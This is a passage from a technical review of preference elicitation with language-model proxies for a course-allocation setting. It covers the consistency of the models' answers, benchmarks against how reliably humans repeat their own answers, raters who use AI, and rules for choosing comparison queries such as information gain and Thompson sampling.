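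For the overall test, they gave each item the dollar value that made the whole group of answers fit best, without assuming how features such as travel time affect value. They then measured the remaining error and used simulated data to check whether chance could explain it. Chance could not explain the error for five of the models in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed the same test in four. The typical remaining error was 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19–45% for hotels, where prices ranged from $100 to $1,000 a night and ratings from half a star to five.

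Two local checks show where the contradictions come from. The path check compares a direct answer about offers A and B with the sum of two answers that go through an intermediate offer, A to M and M to B. The question-type check compares the direct answer with the difference between two separate item values, as in the flight example. The table shows how often the two estimates differed by more than chance, and how often they clearly favored opposite offers:

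| Model | Path: differed | Path: reversed | Question type: differed | Question type: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 4.2% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 1.0% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 0% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 0% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 2.1% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 0% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen's apparent lead in consistency is probably misleading. Its remaining error on hotels was the largest of all, so its answers may have varied too much from call to call for the tests to detect a contradiction.

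Ford and colleagues also split four simple changes, such as a larger apartment, into smaller and smaller steps. As the number of steps rose from two to sixteen, the average disagreement with the direct answer grew from 5.7% to 17.1% of the price for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 8.3% to 36.2% for GPT-OSS 120B. Small errors in each step apparently add up, although four examples are too few to establish a rule.

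The results apply less directly to a proxy that only answers "A or B," because most of the contradictions concern the size of a preference and only the reversals would change a binary answer. Ford and colleagues did not test whether models are more consistent when they choose than when they name a price. The user descriptions were only a sentence or two long and contained no dollar figures, so the models had to invent a scale, and they may have invented a different one for each kind of question. People also contradict themselves when they state what they would pay. Since the study has no human data, Ford and colleagues suggest asking people the same questions to see whether the models are any worse.

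### Circular choices

The usual consistency check for binary answers is transitivity, which rules out cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all three-item sets on average.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend a score from 1940 that is easy to calculate:

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples / largest possible number)

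A score of 1 means no circles. Not every pair has to be compared, because the triples for which all three answers happen to exist give an unbiased estimate of the score. If a school picked 30 schedules and asked the proxy about 40% of the 435 pairs, it would make 174 queries and get about 260 complete triples. The learner's own queries might contain few complete triples, since they can cover so many different schedules. Soumalias and colleagues do not report a transitivity check.

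Pokharel and colleagues used three small models to rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. They measured ζ and the similarity between two rankings built from separate sets of comparisons. Llama had the best ζ on all four datasets. Qwen had the most stable rankings on all four but the worst ζ on three. A model's comparisons can thus often contradict each other and still produce nearly the same ranking each time.

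Reported rates of circular answers vary a lot. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), which used summaries of documents, the average rate ranged from 0.8% to 4.1% depending on the judge. Most documents had no circular answers, and a few documents whose summaries were hard to tell apart accounted for most of the total. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), where models judged long-form answers to questions, the rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

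Some circular preferences come from the order in which the options are presented. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Llama 4 chose between situations that broke different moral principles. At one level of severity its choices fitted a single ranking of seven principles, but they became circular when the two situations swapped places. Brocai and Becker counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie, and then found essentially no full circles in any of their six models. Most of the remaining inconsistencies were milder, with a model treating A and B as equal, and B and C as equal, but preferring A to C. That can be reasonable if the two small differences add up to a noticeable one.

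This suggests that circular triples come mainly from pairs of options that are close in utility, but a result from Pokharel and colleagues counts against it. Under a simple Bradley-Terry model, circular triples should become rarer as the list of options grows, because most options are then far apart. In their study, the rate hardly changed.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested the idea more directly. Suppose a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. If its choices come from a single set of utilities with ordinary random noise, it should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. (Bradley-Terry implies 90%.) Seven open models compared 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain on every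 task, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from a mixture of several internally consistent rankings, as if a different voter answered each time. The mixture often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings needed to describe the answers varied widely. For Gemma 4 31B, it was only one on three of the tasks but about three on jokes. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, it was nearly five on the moral dilemmas.

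None of these models was answering for a particular user. A detailed description of the user might reduce the mixture to a single ranking, or the proxy might switch between several readings of the description. In the second case, a learner that fits one utility function would average the readings, and the average might not match what the student meant.

A lack of circles is limited evidence that a proxy is accurate because, as Pokharel and colleagues point out, ζ cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. For example, a proxy that ignored the student's paragraph and ranked every schedule by what students in general prefer would never contradict itself, even when its answers were wrong for that student.

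## Checking the answers against real people

Someone has to ask the student herself to find out whether a proxy is answering for her or for students in general. But her answers are a less reliable standard than a simulated student's utilities, which stay fixed. A real student may pick schedule A on Monday and schedule B on Thursday without having learned anything in between.

### How often people repeat their own answers

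Researchers can measure this inconsistency by asking a person the same queries twice, some days or weeks apart. Call the share of matching answers r. If the student repeats herself on 80% of queries, it would be unfair to expect a proxy to match 100% of her answers. Researchers therefore often report

normalized accuracy = proxy accuracy / r

A proxy that matches 72% of this student's answers has a normalized accuracy of 72/80, or 90%.

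One of the best-known results about models that imitate individuals is normalized this way. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer question 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to answer a long social survey as that person. The model matched 68.9% of the participants' answers, and the participants matched 81.3% of their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. Dividing the first number by the second gives the 85% that people often quote as the model's accuracy.

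A proxy's accuracy can, however, exceed the repeat rate r. Suppose that on every query, the student has a 90% chance of picking the schedule she really prefers. Her two answers match when both are right or both are wrong, so r is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A proxy that always picked the schedule she really prefers would match 90% of her answers, so its normalized accuracy would be 90/82, or about 110%.

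But suppose she is certain about some queries and has no preference at all on the others. Her answers to those others are coin flips that no proxy can predict, and the ceiling is exactly r. Most people are probably somewhere in between. If her preferences stay the same and she isn't just remembering her earlier answers, then

r ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

When r is 80%, the best possible accuracy is between 80% and 89%, so the proxy that matched 72% of her answers reached between 81% and 90% of that maximum.

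Dividing by r also inflates the score of a proxy whose user answers inconsistently. If someone repeats only 55% of her answers, a proxy that flips a coin has a normalized accuracy of 50/55, or 91%. A normalized accuracy means little without the raw accuracy, r and the score of a simple guess. In the study by Park and colleagues, a model given only demographic facts about each person reached 71%, so the two-hour interview added 14 points.

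The repeat rate also has to be measured on the same kind of query as the accuracy, because a student might repeat nearly all her answers when the two schedules are very different and far fewer when they are similar.

Users sometimes have no stable preference. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that users often know too little about a subject to have complete preferences, and may be unable to say what they want until someone helps them work it out. A first-year student may have no opinion about two finance electives until a query makes her think about them. If her answer changes after the school explains the electives, it isn't obvious which answer the proxy should have matched.

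### Digital twins and personalized judges

A digital twin is a model that answers as a specific person, using a large record of that person's earlier answers. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues asked over 2,000 Americans more than 500 questions and repeated some of the questions later. Twins matched about 72% of the answers the researchers had held back, while people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalized accuracy of about 88%.

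Several of the same researchers then ran a harder test. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues gave people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2. The detailed personal records helped the twins capture relative differences between people but did little to improve predictions of any one person's exact answers.

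Part of the contrast comes from the new questions, which were less like the ones in the record. The two measures also capture different things. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a model that answers yes for everybody is right 80% of the time, but its answers don't show how people differ, so they don't improve the correlation across people. A course-allocation system needs those differences, because it could offer every student the most popular schedule without asking any questions.

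Models that judge on behalf of a described person have a similar problem. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave models a short persona and asked which of two options that person would prefer. Agreement with the real people was low and inconsistent, which the researchers attributed to personas that were too simple to predict much. When the models could state their certainty, agreement on high-certainty answers to two-option questions rose above 80%. Other people who saw the same personas did about as well as the models overall, which suggests that the personas lacked the information needed to do better.

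A proxy could use stated certainty to pass hard queries to the student. How much this would help depends on how many queries she still had to answer, which could be a lot if the system asks mostly close questions.

### What people write about themselves

In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025), participants described in their own words how they felt about roles they might receive, and a language model turned each description into utilities for an allocation procedure. This avoids a concern with the course experiments, where a model wrote the descriptions and another model may have found them unusually easy to interpret. The study tests whether people's prose contains usable preferences, but it doesn't test whether a proxy can answer hundreds of questions from that prose, because it skips comparison queries.

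Written descriptions seem most useful when a system knows little else about the user. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared these descriptions with collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the choices of people with similar histories. Text did much better when the history was short and remained competitive as the history grew. A model could also condense the text into a small table of features that kept most of its predictive value. Combining the text, the table and the history consistently gave the best predictions.

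*Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (2025) reports that models predicted a user's ratings better from the user's reviews of specific items than from a general description of the user's tastes. On one dataset, using reviews raised the rank correlation between OpenAI o3's predictions and the true ratings by 0.147 and reduced the typical error by 13%. Small models improved further when they first wrote a review as the user might have and then predicted the rating.

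A school could try this by asking the student to comment on four or five courses she has already taken. A comment like "I dropped marketing because half the grade was group work" would help a proxy judge every other course with group projects, and she might not think to include it in a general paragraph. However, the evidence is about ratings of single items, and a schedule also depends on how its courses fit together.

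### Forty questions about heart transplants

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with a simple formula more directly, using real people's answers as the ground truth. The researchers asked members of academic communities what a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. Each query showed two sets of results for the whole system. In one example, option B had a higher waiting-list survival rate than option A (67.4% against 53.5%) but gave fewer transplants to patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call."

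The learner assumed a linear utility function, which multiplies each of six outcomes by a weight and adds the results. The outcomes were life years gained, survival on the waiting list, the overall transplant rate, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance the hearts travel. An algorithm chose each query so that the answer would rule out many of the remaining combinations of weights. The 26 people who finished needed about 40 queries on average, ranging from 17 to 74. Those who gave up stopped after about eight.

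Each participant then answered ten more randomly chosen queries. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers. An answer of "too close to call" counted as a miss unless the two utilities were exactly equal. Without those answers, the figure was 80.0%.

Most of the misses were on pairs that the formula rated as close. Zilberstein and colleagues also tried counting an answer as predicted if the formula scored the chosen option no more than a set tolerance below the other. With a tolerance of 0.1, accuracy was 91.2%. The concentration of misses on close pairs fits the Bradley-Terry model, but new random queries cannot separate participants' slips from flaws in the formula. Repeating some queries would have helped.

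Thirteen of the participants had also explained some of their choices in writing. For them, the researchers tried three ways of using a language model:

- The basic method gives the model the participant's earlier answers and explanations, and asks it to predict the new answers.
- The heuristic method adds the fitted weights to the prompt.
- The gated method uses the formula when the predicted utility gap is more than 0.1 and the heuristic method when it is smaller.

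The formula alone was right on 82.3% of these participants' queries. None of the language-model methods did better:

| Model | Basic | Heuristic | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.6% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.1% | 79.2% | 77.7% |

The sample is only 130 answers, ten from each of 13 people. The formula got 107 correct, against 103 for the best language-model result, and a difference of four is too small to show that the formula is better. The gap to the basic method is more convincing, at 12 answers for GPT-6 Luna and 23 for GPT-5.4 mini.

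The gated results are more surprising. With GPT-6 Luna, the gated method got six fewer answers right than the formula did. The method copies the formula whenever the gap is wide, so any difference between the two has to come from close pairs, where one might expect a written explanation to help most because the numbers barely separate the options.

The basic method is the relevant one for anyone building a proxy, because it resembles a proxy that works from a record of past choices. Once a user has answered about 40 well-chosen queries, fitting weights to the answers seems to work at least as well as showing the answers to a model. But 40 queries were enough only because there were just six weights to learn. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that for utility functions without such a simple form, the information needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.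 For a student choosing among 25 courses, some of which overlap, there are many more numbers to learn, and a paragraph of prose may be more useful to her.

The participants also differed a lot. Judging by its scores, the formula was right on only 69% of queries for the 13 people who wrote no explanations. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that people who wrote explanations were more engaged and answered more consistently. If so, some of the 13-point difference comes from the quality of the ground truth.

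### When experts disagree

Researchers can ask several people the same question instead of asking one person twice. How often those people agree limits how accurate a judge of general quality can be, and agreement can be very low even among experts.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test from AI safety researchers' opinions of research proposals. A model wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each set of them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To estimate agreement, Baig and colleagues compared a researcher's preferences with the scores from the other pair, whose discussion that researcher had not heard.

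Before the discussions, agreement was 53%, barely better than chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. Keeping only the revised preferences that researchers held with strong confidence raised agreement to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

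This estimate takes the score for each proposal from a randomly chosen researcher, so a strict scorer may have rated one proposal and a generous scorer the other. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 out of 100 tests of this size, so even the top score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, and differences of a few points between them mean little with so few pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, even though both were among the strongest models at the time on general tests of AI agents.

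Scores near chance could also come from a consistent mistake. Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs that compared proposals for different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models put too much weight on how directly each one answers it.

The researchers also had an advantage over the models, because they could talk to a colleague before settling on a score. The result applies only loosely to a course proxy, since nobody asked the models to predict a particular researcher's taste. Its clearest lesson is about the labels, because Baig and colleagues got respectable agreement by discarding the close pairs, which may be the most useful ones for a learner to query.

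A test provides no way to estimate the ceiling on accuracy if only one person judged each pair. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to predict how 15 annotators had judged 1,242 pairs of chatbot answers. The annotators completed 87 tasks each on average, or about 1,300 in all, so most pairs apparently had only one annotator. The best ranked entry averaged 57% over five criteria, where random guessing among the four possible answers would get 25%.

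The accuracies behind that average also vary widely. The winner was right about which answer was safer 94% of the time, but right about which was better overall 39% of the time. The organizers' baseline, a plain prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, reached 50% on overall quality.

### Standing in for a group

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life each would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, even though the model had no information about that person.

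A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by picking the popular answer. Suppose that for every pair of stories, 70% of people prefer the same life. Two randomly chosen people agree when both are in the majority or both are in the minority, which happens 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always picks the popular life agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, 12 points more often, even though it is wrong whenever someone prefers the less popular life.

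The same arithmetic affects the most careful procedure for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, objected that researchers usually report a percentage of agreement with no rule for how much is enough. Their test works as follows:

1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 examples.
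2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each example, she measures how well that person's label agrees with the other people's labels, and how well the model's label does.
3. She counts the share of examples on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. A tie counts toward both.
4. A statistical test checks whether the model's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the people are crowd workers and 0.2 when they are experts.
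5. She repeats this for each person. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the model's label is at least as good as one crowd worker's on 84% of examples, and the worker's is at least as good as the model's on 88%. The model needs to beat 78% (88% minus 10 points) by more than chance would explain. Its 84% is above that threshold, but with only 50 examples the difference might not be statistically significant.

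If a model passes, a researcher has a reason to use it, with the same prompt, instead of recruiting another person from the same group for the same task. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed. Showing a model worked examples generally helped, but asking it to reason step by step had no similar benefit. In the course study, however, a reasoning template made the largest difference, perhaps because comparing two schedules takes more steps than labeling a text.

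Passing the test gives no reason to trust the model as a proxy for one particular student. For example, four students might compare schedules that differ only in the time of day. Three of them always prefer mornings, as does the model, and the fourth always prefers afternoons. When the researcher sets the fourth student aside and compares her and the model with the other three, the model wins easily because it always agrees with them and she never does. The model ties with each of the other three students, which also counts as a win after the allowance is subtracted. It therefore beats all four students, even though it is wrong about every one of the fourth student's preferences.

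Calderon and colleagues offer variants for tasks with a single expert and for subjective tasks where minority opinions matter. A school could treat the student as the expert on her own preferences and test whether the model matches her answers better than, say, a friend who has read the same description. That would be a fairer test of a proxy, but it would not show how close the model comes to her own repeat rate. She would also have to label the examples herself.

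### Raters who use AI

All of these checks assume that the human answers came from humans. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a 404 Media investigation, that several contractors who help improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Contractors on some of these projects rate and critique ChatGPT's answers. One contractor told Cox that firings for this happen "all the time," and another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

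Neither the contractors nor the company gave a rate, and the sources were a handful of anonymous workers. Any count of firings would also miss people who were careful enough not to get caught. Internal rules bar reviewers from using AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Reviewers instead judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work, looking for signs such as repeated words, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. A choice between A and B has no wording to inspect, so speed may be the only one of these signs that applies.

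Labels that come from AI make a proxy look better than it is. Suppose a proxy matches 72% of real human answers and 90% of answers from another language model, because the two models share habits. If a fifth of the "human" labels secretly come from that model, measured accuracy is

(0.8 × 72%) + (0.2 × 90%) = 75.6%

Careless raters, by contrast, lower the measured accuracy. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. If a tenth of the labels were random, the same proxy would score 69.8%. A dataset with both problems could produce a measured accuracy close to the true one, so both could go unnoticed.

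Repeat questions would expose people who click at random, but might make people who use a chatbot look like the best raters in the pool, since a model often gives the same answer twice. Chatbot answers also affect statistical methods that correct a model's answers with a small set of human ones, because these methods treat the human set as the truth. A student testing her own proxy has less reason to cheat than a paid contractor, though after 30 similar schedules she too might paste the next pair into a chatbot. A school could ask a sample of students to answer a few dozen queries in a supervised room, and repeat some of them to estimate r as well.

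## How the next comparison is chosen, and when informative means hard

A proxy can answer any number of comparison queries, but each answer takes computation. In the course study, a query takes about 330 input tokens, so asking about all 1.4 billion pairs of schedules would take roughly 470 billion input tokens per student and nearly as many output tokens. Soumalias and colleagues stop at about 300 queries, so the acquisition function has to select about 300 pairs worth asking about.

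Most pairs would teach the learner very little. The usual measure is entropy, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the learner's probability that the answer will be A. If p is 0.5, the learner assigns both answers equal probability, and the entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit. If p is 0.99, the entropy is 0.08 bits. A query that compares a student's two favorite courses with two she hardly wants usually has low entropy, because her form already makes the answer predictable.

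Wrong answers lower the yield further. Suppose a proxy is right 72% of the time, and its errors are independent and equally likely on every query. Then even the best query provides at most 1 − H(0.72), or 0.14 bits. Identifying one of 53,130 schedules takes 15.7 bits, so a learner starting from nothing would need at least 109 answers, compared with about 30 from someone who was right 90% of the time. The form gives the learner some information to start with, but with 300 answers from such a proxy, it still can't waste many queries.

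*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) gives theoretical support for letting the learner choose its own comparisons, for utility functions that are weighted sums of an option's features. When the answers contain errors, learning is generally hard from pairs the learner did not choose, but efficient when it can construct its own. Any five courses make a recognizable schedule, so the common objection that people can't make sense of pairs a program invents applies less to courses.

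### Two queries that look equally uncertain

The simplest acquisition function picks the pair whose answer the learner is least able to predict. To see where this goes wrong, suppose the learner has narrowed a student's preferences down to two equally likely possibilities: she mainly wants a free day, or she mainly wants morning labs.

In one query, she chooses between a schedule with free Fridays and afternoon labs and one with morning labs and no free day. She picks the first with probability 0.9 if she wants the free day and 0.1 if she wants morning labs. In another query, the two schedules are nearly identical, but the first has a slightly shorter Friday and the second has a slightly earlier lab. She then picks the first with probability 0.55 if she wants the free day and 0.45 if she wants morning labs.

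The chance that she picks the first schedule, averaged over the two possibilities, is 50% for both queries. Both therefore have an entropy of 1 bit, and the simple rule gives them the same score. But her answer about the free day would nearly reveal what she wants, while her answer about the near-tie would be almost random whatever she wants.

Expected information gain separates the two:

information gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

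The averages are over the utility functions the learner still considers possible. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the student's preferences. For the free-day query, the gain is 1 − 0.47, or 0.53 bits. For the near-tie, it is 1 − 0.993, or 0.007 bits. Whether informative queries are hard therefore depends on which kind of uncertainty the rule uses to choose them.

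Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) made this argument about robots that learn from comparisons in *Asking Easy Questions*. A popular rule, called volume removal, chose questions to eliminate as many candidate utility functions as possible with each answer. If a user's preferred speed for a robot could be anything from 0 to 10 meters per second, this rule might ask her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, because the answer would cut the range in half, even though she could hardly tell the two speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical options get the best possible score under volume removal, although the robot learns nothing from the answer. Information gain, the paper's alternative, gives identical options the worst possible score. It also led to faster learning in simulations, and users reported that its questions were easier.

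*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) develops the same approach further and includes a study in which 15 people trained a robot arm using volume-removal queries. One found it tricky to tell what the queries were about. Several disliked waiting about 45 seconds for each new query, a wait that would matter less with a proxy.

Information gain also provides a natural stopping point. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking from each query's gain and stop when no query's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.01 bits, the learner would ask about the free day but not about the near-tie.

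All of this relies on the learner's predictions of how the answerer will behave. Suppose the student's paragraph mentions neither Fridays nor labs. The proxy then has to guess on the free-day query, but a learner that assumes the proxy is 90% reliable will assign 90% probability to the guessed preference, even though the guess is no evidence of what the student prefers.

A learner can also go wrong by assuming the same error rate on every query. The second term of the formula is then the same for every pair, so the learner maximizes information gain by choosing the pairs whose answers are hardest to predict, including near-ties. The learner avoids near-ties only if it expects more errors on them, as it does under the Bradley-Terry model.

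### Looking for the best schedule

Some acquisition functions choose comparisons that help find a very good schedule, rather than ones that help learn all of the student's preferences. Soumalias and colleagues took theirs from *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), which compared ways of choosing pairs of chatbot answers for raters to judge.

The better rules need a measure of the learner's uncertainty. In the course study, the learner is an ensemble of ten neural networks that start from different random settings and each estimate a schedule's value. The learner probably has enough evidence about a schedule when the estimates are close together, but not when they are spread out. The networks are built so that an empty schedule is worth nothing and adding a course never lowers a schedule's value.

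Apart from choosing pairs at random, the study tested these rules:

- Boltzmann exploration uses a single estimate of each option's value and ignores uncertainty. It draws two options at random, with chances proportional to exp(value/τ). When the "temperature" τ is low, it nearly always draws options that already look good.
- Infomax has each network predict the probability that A will win, and picks the pair on which the predictions vary most. The variance is 0.16 for the free-day query and 0.0025 for the near-tie, so infomax prefers the free-day query, as information gain does.
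- Double Thompson sampling picks a network at random and takes the schedule that this network rates highest. It then picks networks at random again until one has a different favorite, and the query compares the two favorites.

Double Thompson sampling picks two schedules that each have some chance of being the best, but it does not account for whether the answerer can tell them apart. The schedules that two networks rate highest may both be excellent and have almost the same true utility. If any of these rules makes queries hard for the proxy, it is most likely this one.

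Double Thompson sampling was also the most successful method in the chatbot experiments. It needed about a tenth of the 30,000 queries that ordinary sampling used to reach the same quality. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept refining its estimates of answers that were clearly poor. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a model as the rater, and its labels were noisy: when given the same query twice, it gave the same label only 62% of the time on average. No predictor could get more than about 74% of such labels right, which is close to the course proxy's accuracy. Double Thompson sampling can evidently work despite that much error, at least when the errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, as they did in these experiments.

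Kobalczyk and colleagues chose pairs for their proxy with another rule, the expected utility of the best option:

EUBO(A, B) = average of max(u(A), u(B))

The average again runs over the utilities that the learner considers possible. The larger of two numbers equals their mean plus half the distance between them, so we can rewrite the formula as

EUBO(A, B) = (average of u(A) + average of u(B)) / 2 + (average size of the utility gap) / 2

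The rule therefore favors pairs of options that are both good and likely to be far apart. A near-tie between two excellent schedules scores well on the first part and almost zero on the second. In their tests, the rule's advantage over random pairs grew as the number of comparisons allowed per trial fell from 32 to 8. A school that can collect many answers may therefore gain less from using such a rule.

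### How accuracy depends on the utility gap

The choice of rule matters more because judges based on language models have done worse on close pairs than on distant ones. In the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of comparisons between chatbots of similar quality and on nearly all comparisons between very unequal ones. In RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method in which a model compares images of a robot at work, the model also did worse on close pairs. The people in the heart-transplant study were hardest to predict on close pairs too.

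The acquisition function uses the learner's estimate of the utility gap, not the true gap, so a breakdown of the course proxy's accuracy by true gap, which the study lacks, wouldn't fully answer the question. Suppose a student forgot to enter an overlap on the form but described it in her paragraph. The learner might rate two schedules as equal when one is much worse, and the proxy could answer correctly by reading the paragraph. The query would be informative but easy, because the proxy has information that the learner lacks. Such queries should become rarer as the learner picks up what the paragraph contains.

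In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) measured how well the estimated gap between two answers predicts the difficulty of comparing them. They trained a chatbot on pairs of its own answers and used the chatbot's implied ratings to estimate the gap in each pair. The right answer had the higher rating in 54–55% of the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps and 61–63% of those with the largest, so the estimated gap is a fairly weak guide to difficulty.

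Training on the closest pairs still worked better than training on random ones, and training on the most distant pairs worked worst. But the labels came from the same scoring model that defined the ground truth, so even the close pairs were labeled correctly. A proxy would mislabel some of them, and the advantage might shrink or disappear.

Choosing queries by information gain can still lead to near-ties in later rounds. At first, the learner's candidate utility functions differ widely, and there are plenty of queries like the one about the free day. Later, the remaining candidates may differ only slightly on any pair. If two candidates put the utility gap at −0.2 and 0.2, the answer gives 0.007 bits. If they put it at 2.8 and 3.2, the answer gives only 0.001 bits, less than a fifth as much, because the student would almost certainly pick the same schedule in both cases.

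This fits Bıyık and colleagues' finding that choosing questions by information gain produced particularly easy ones at the start of learning. It also means that informative queries should become harder over time under almost any sensible selection rule. Soumalias and colleagues also expected this, although their proxy's measured accuracy stayed roughly level.

### When near-ties are worth asking about

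Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a learner should seek out near-ties. Their goal is to order every pair correctly, which only requires knowing whether the gap between the two items is above or below zero. If the plausible range for a gap is 1 to 5, the order is already clear, so further queries about that pair are wasted even though the range is wide. If the range is −0.2 to 0.3, the order is still uncertain. A rule that only tries to shrink the widest range would wrongly choose the first pair.

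Small gaps take many answers to settle because the width of the plausible range shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Halving the gap therefore roughly quadruples the number needed. The calculation also assumes that errors average out. If a proxy has misread the paragraph, more answers will only make the learner more confident in the wrong order.

A school has little reason to collect this much detail about mediocre schedules that the student probably won't get. A good rule for course allocation would concentrate on the schedules she might actually receive. Those include more than her favorite, because popular courses fill up and the school may have to fall back on her fifth or fiftieth choice.

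### Options that are too different

Options can also be hard to compare because they are too far apart. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, build this into their model of the answerer. They assume that each user has an ideal option and prefers whichever option is closer to it:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d(B) − d(A)) / (σ √(d(A)² + d(B)²))))

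Here d is the squared distance from an option to the user's ideal, and σ sets how error-prone the user is. Her errors grow as options get farther from that ideal.

Suppose a learner's best guess is that someone likes a room at 20°C, and her real ideal is 21°C. With σ at 0.5, the model gives these chances that she picks the better option:

| Options | Picks the better option |
|---|---|
| 19.9°C or 20.1°C | 63% |
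| 19°C or 21°C | 88% |
| 10°C or 30°C | 63% |

The rooms in the first pair are too similar to tell apart. In the last pair, both rooms are so uncomfortable that she has trouble saying which is worse. Information gain calculated with this model favors pairs that are a moderate distance apart, on either side of the learner's best guess.

Nadagouda and colleagues also avoid a full calculation for every pair by working out the ideal pair directly and then searching for real options close to it. In a test on text summaries using one real user's preferences, this method predicted her choices about as well as scoring every pair did, and took much less time. A similar shortcut would help with 1.4 billion pairs of schedules.

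But they assume that people are unreliable when comparing very different options, and their experiments don't test this assumption. It also isn't clear how the idea carries over to a proxy. The proxy has to judge only one swap when two schedules share four courses, but it has to weigh ten courses and all their overlaps when they share none. The second comparison might well be harder even when the utility gap is large, and the Bradley-Terry model wouldn't capture this because it depends only on the gap.

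### Screening out unanswerable queries

Before sending a query, a system can also ask a language model whether the user could answer it. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025) tried this in *MAPLE* with simulated users who described the car routes they wanted, such as safe and scenic ones. A simulated user could not answer if two routes were too similar on the features that mattered most to her.

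Users could answer about 64% of randomly chosen queries, but only 43% of those that the acquisition function ranked highest. This is unusually direct evidence that informative queries can be hard. However, the rule in question scores each pair by

average of (1 − max(p, 1 − p))

which is the chance of the less likely answer, averaged over the candidate utility functions. The free-day query scores 0.10 and the near-tie scores 0.45. This rule actively prefers the near-tie, so the drop from 64% to 43% may say more about the rule than about informative queries in general.

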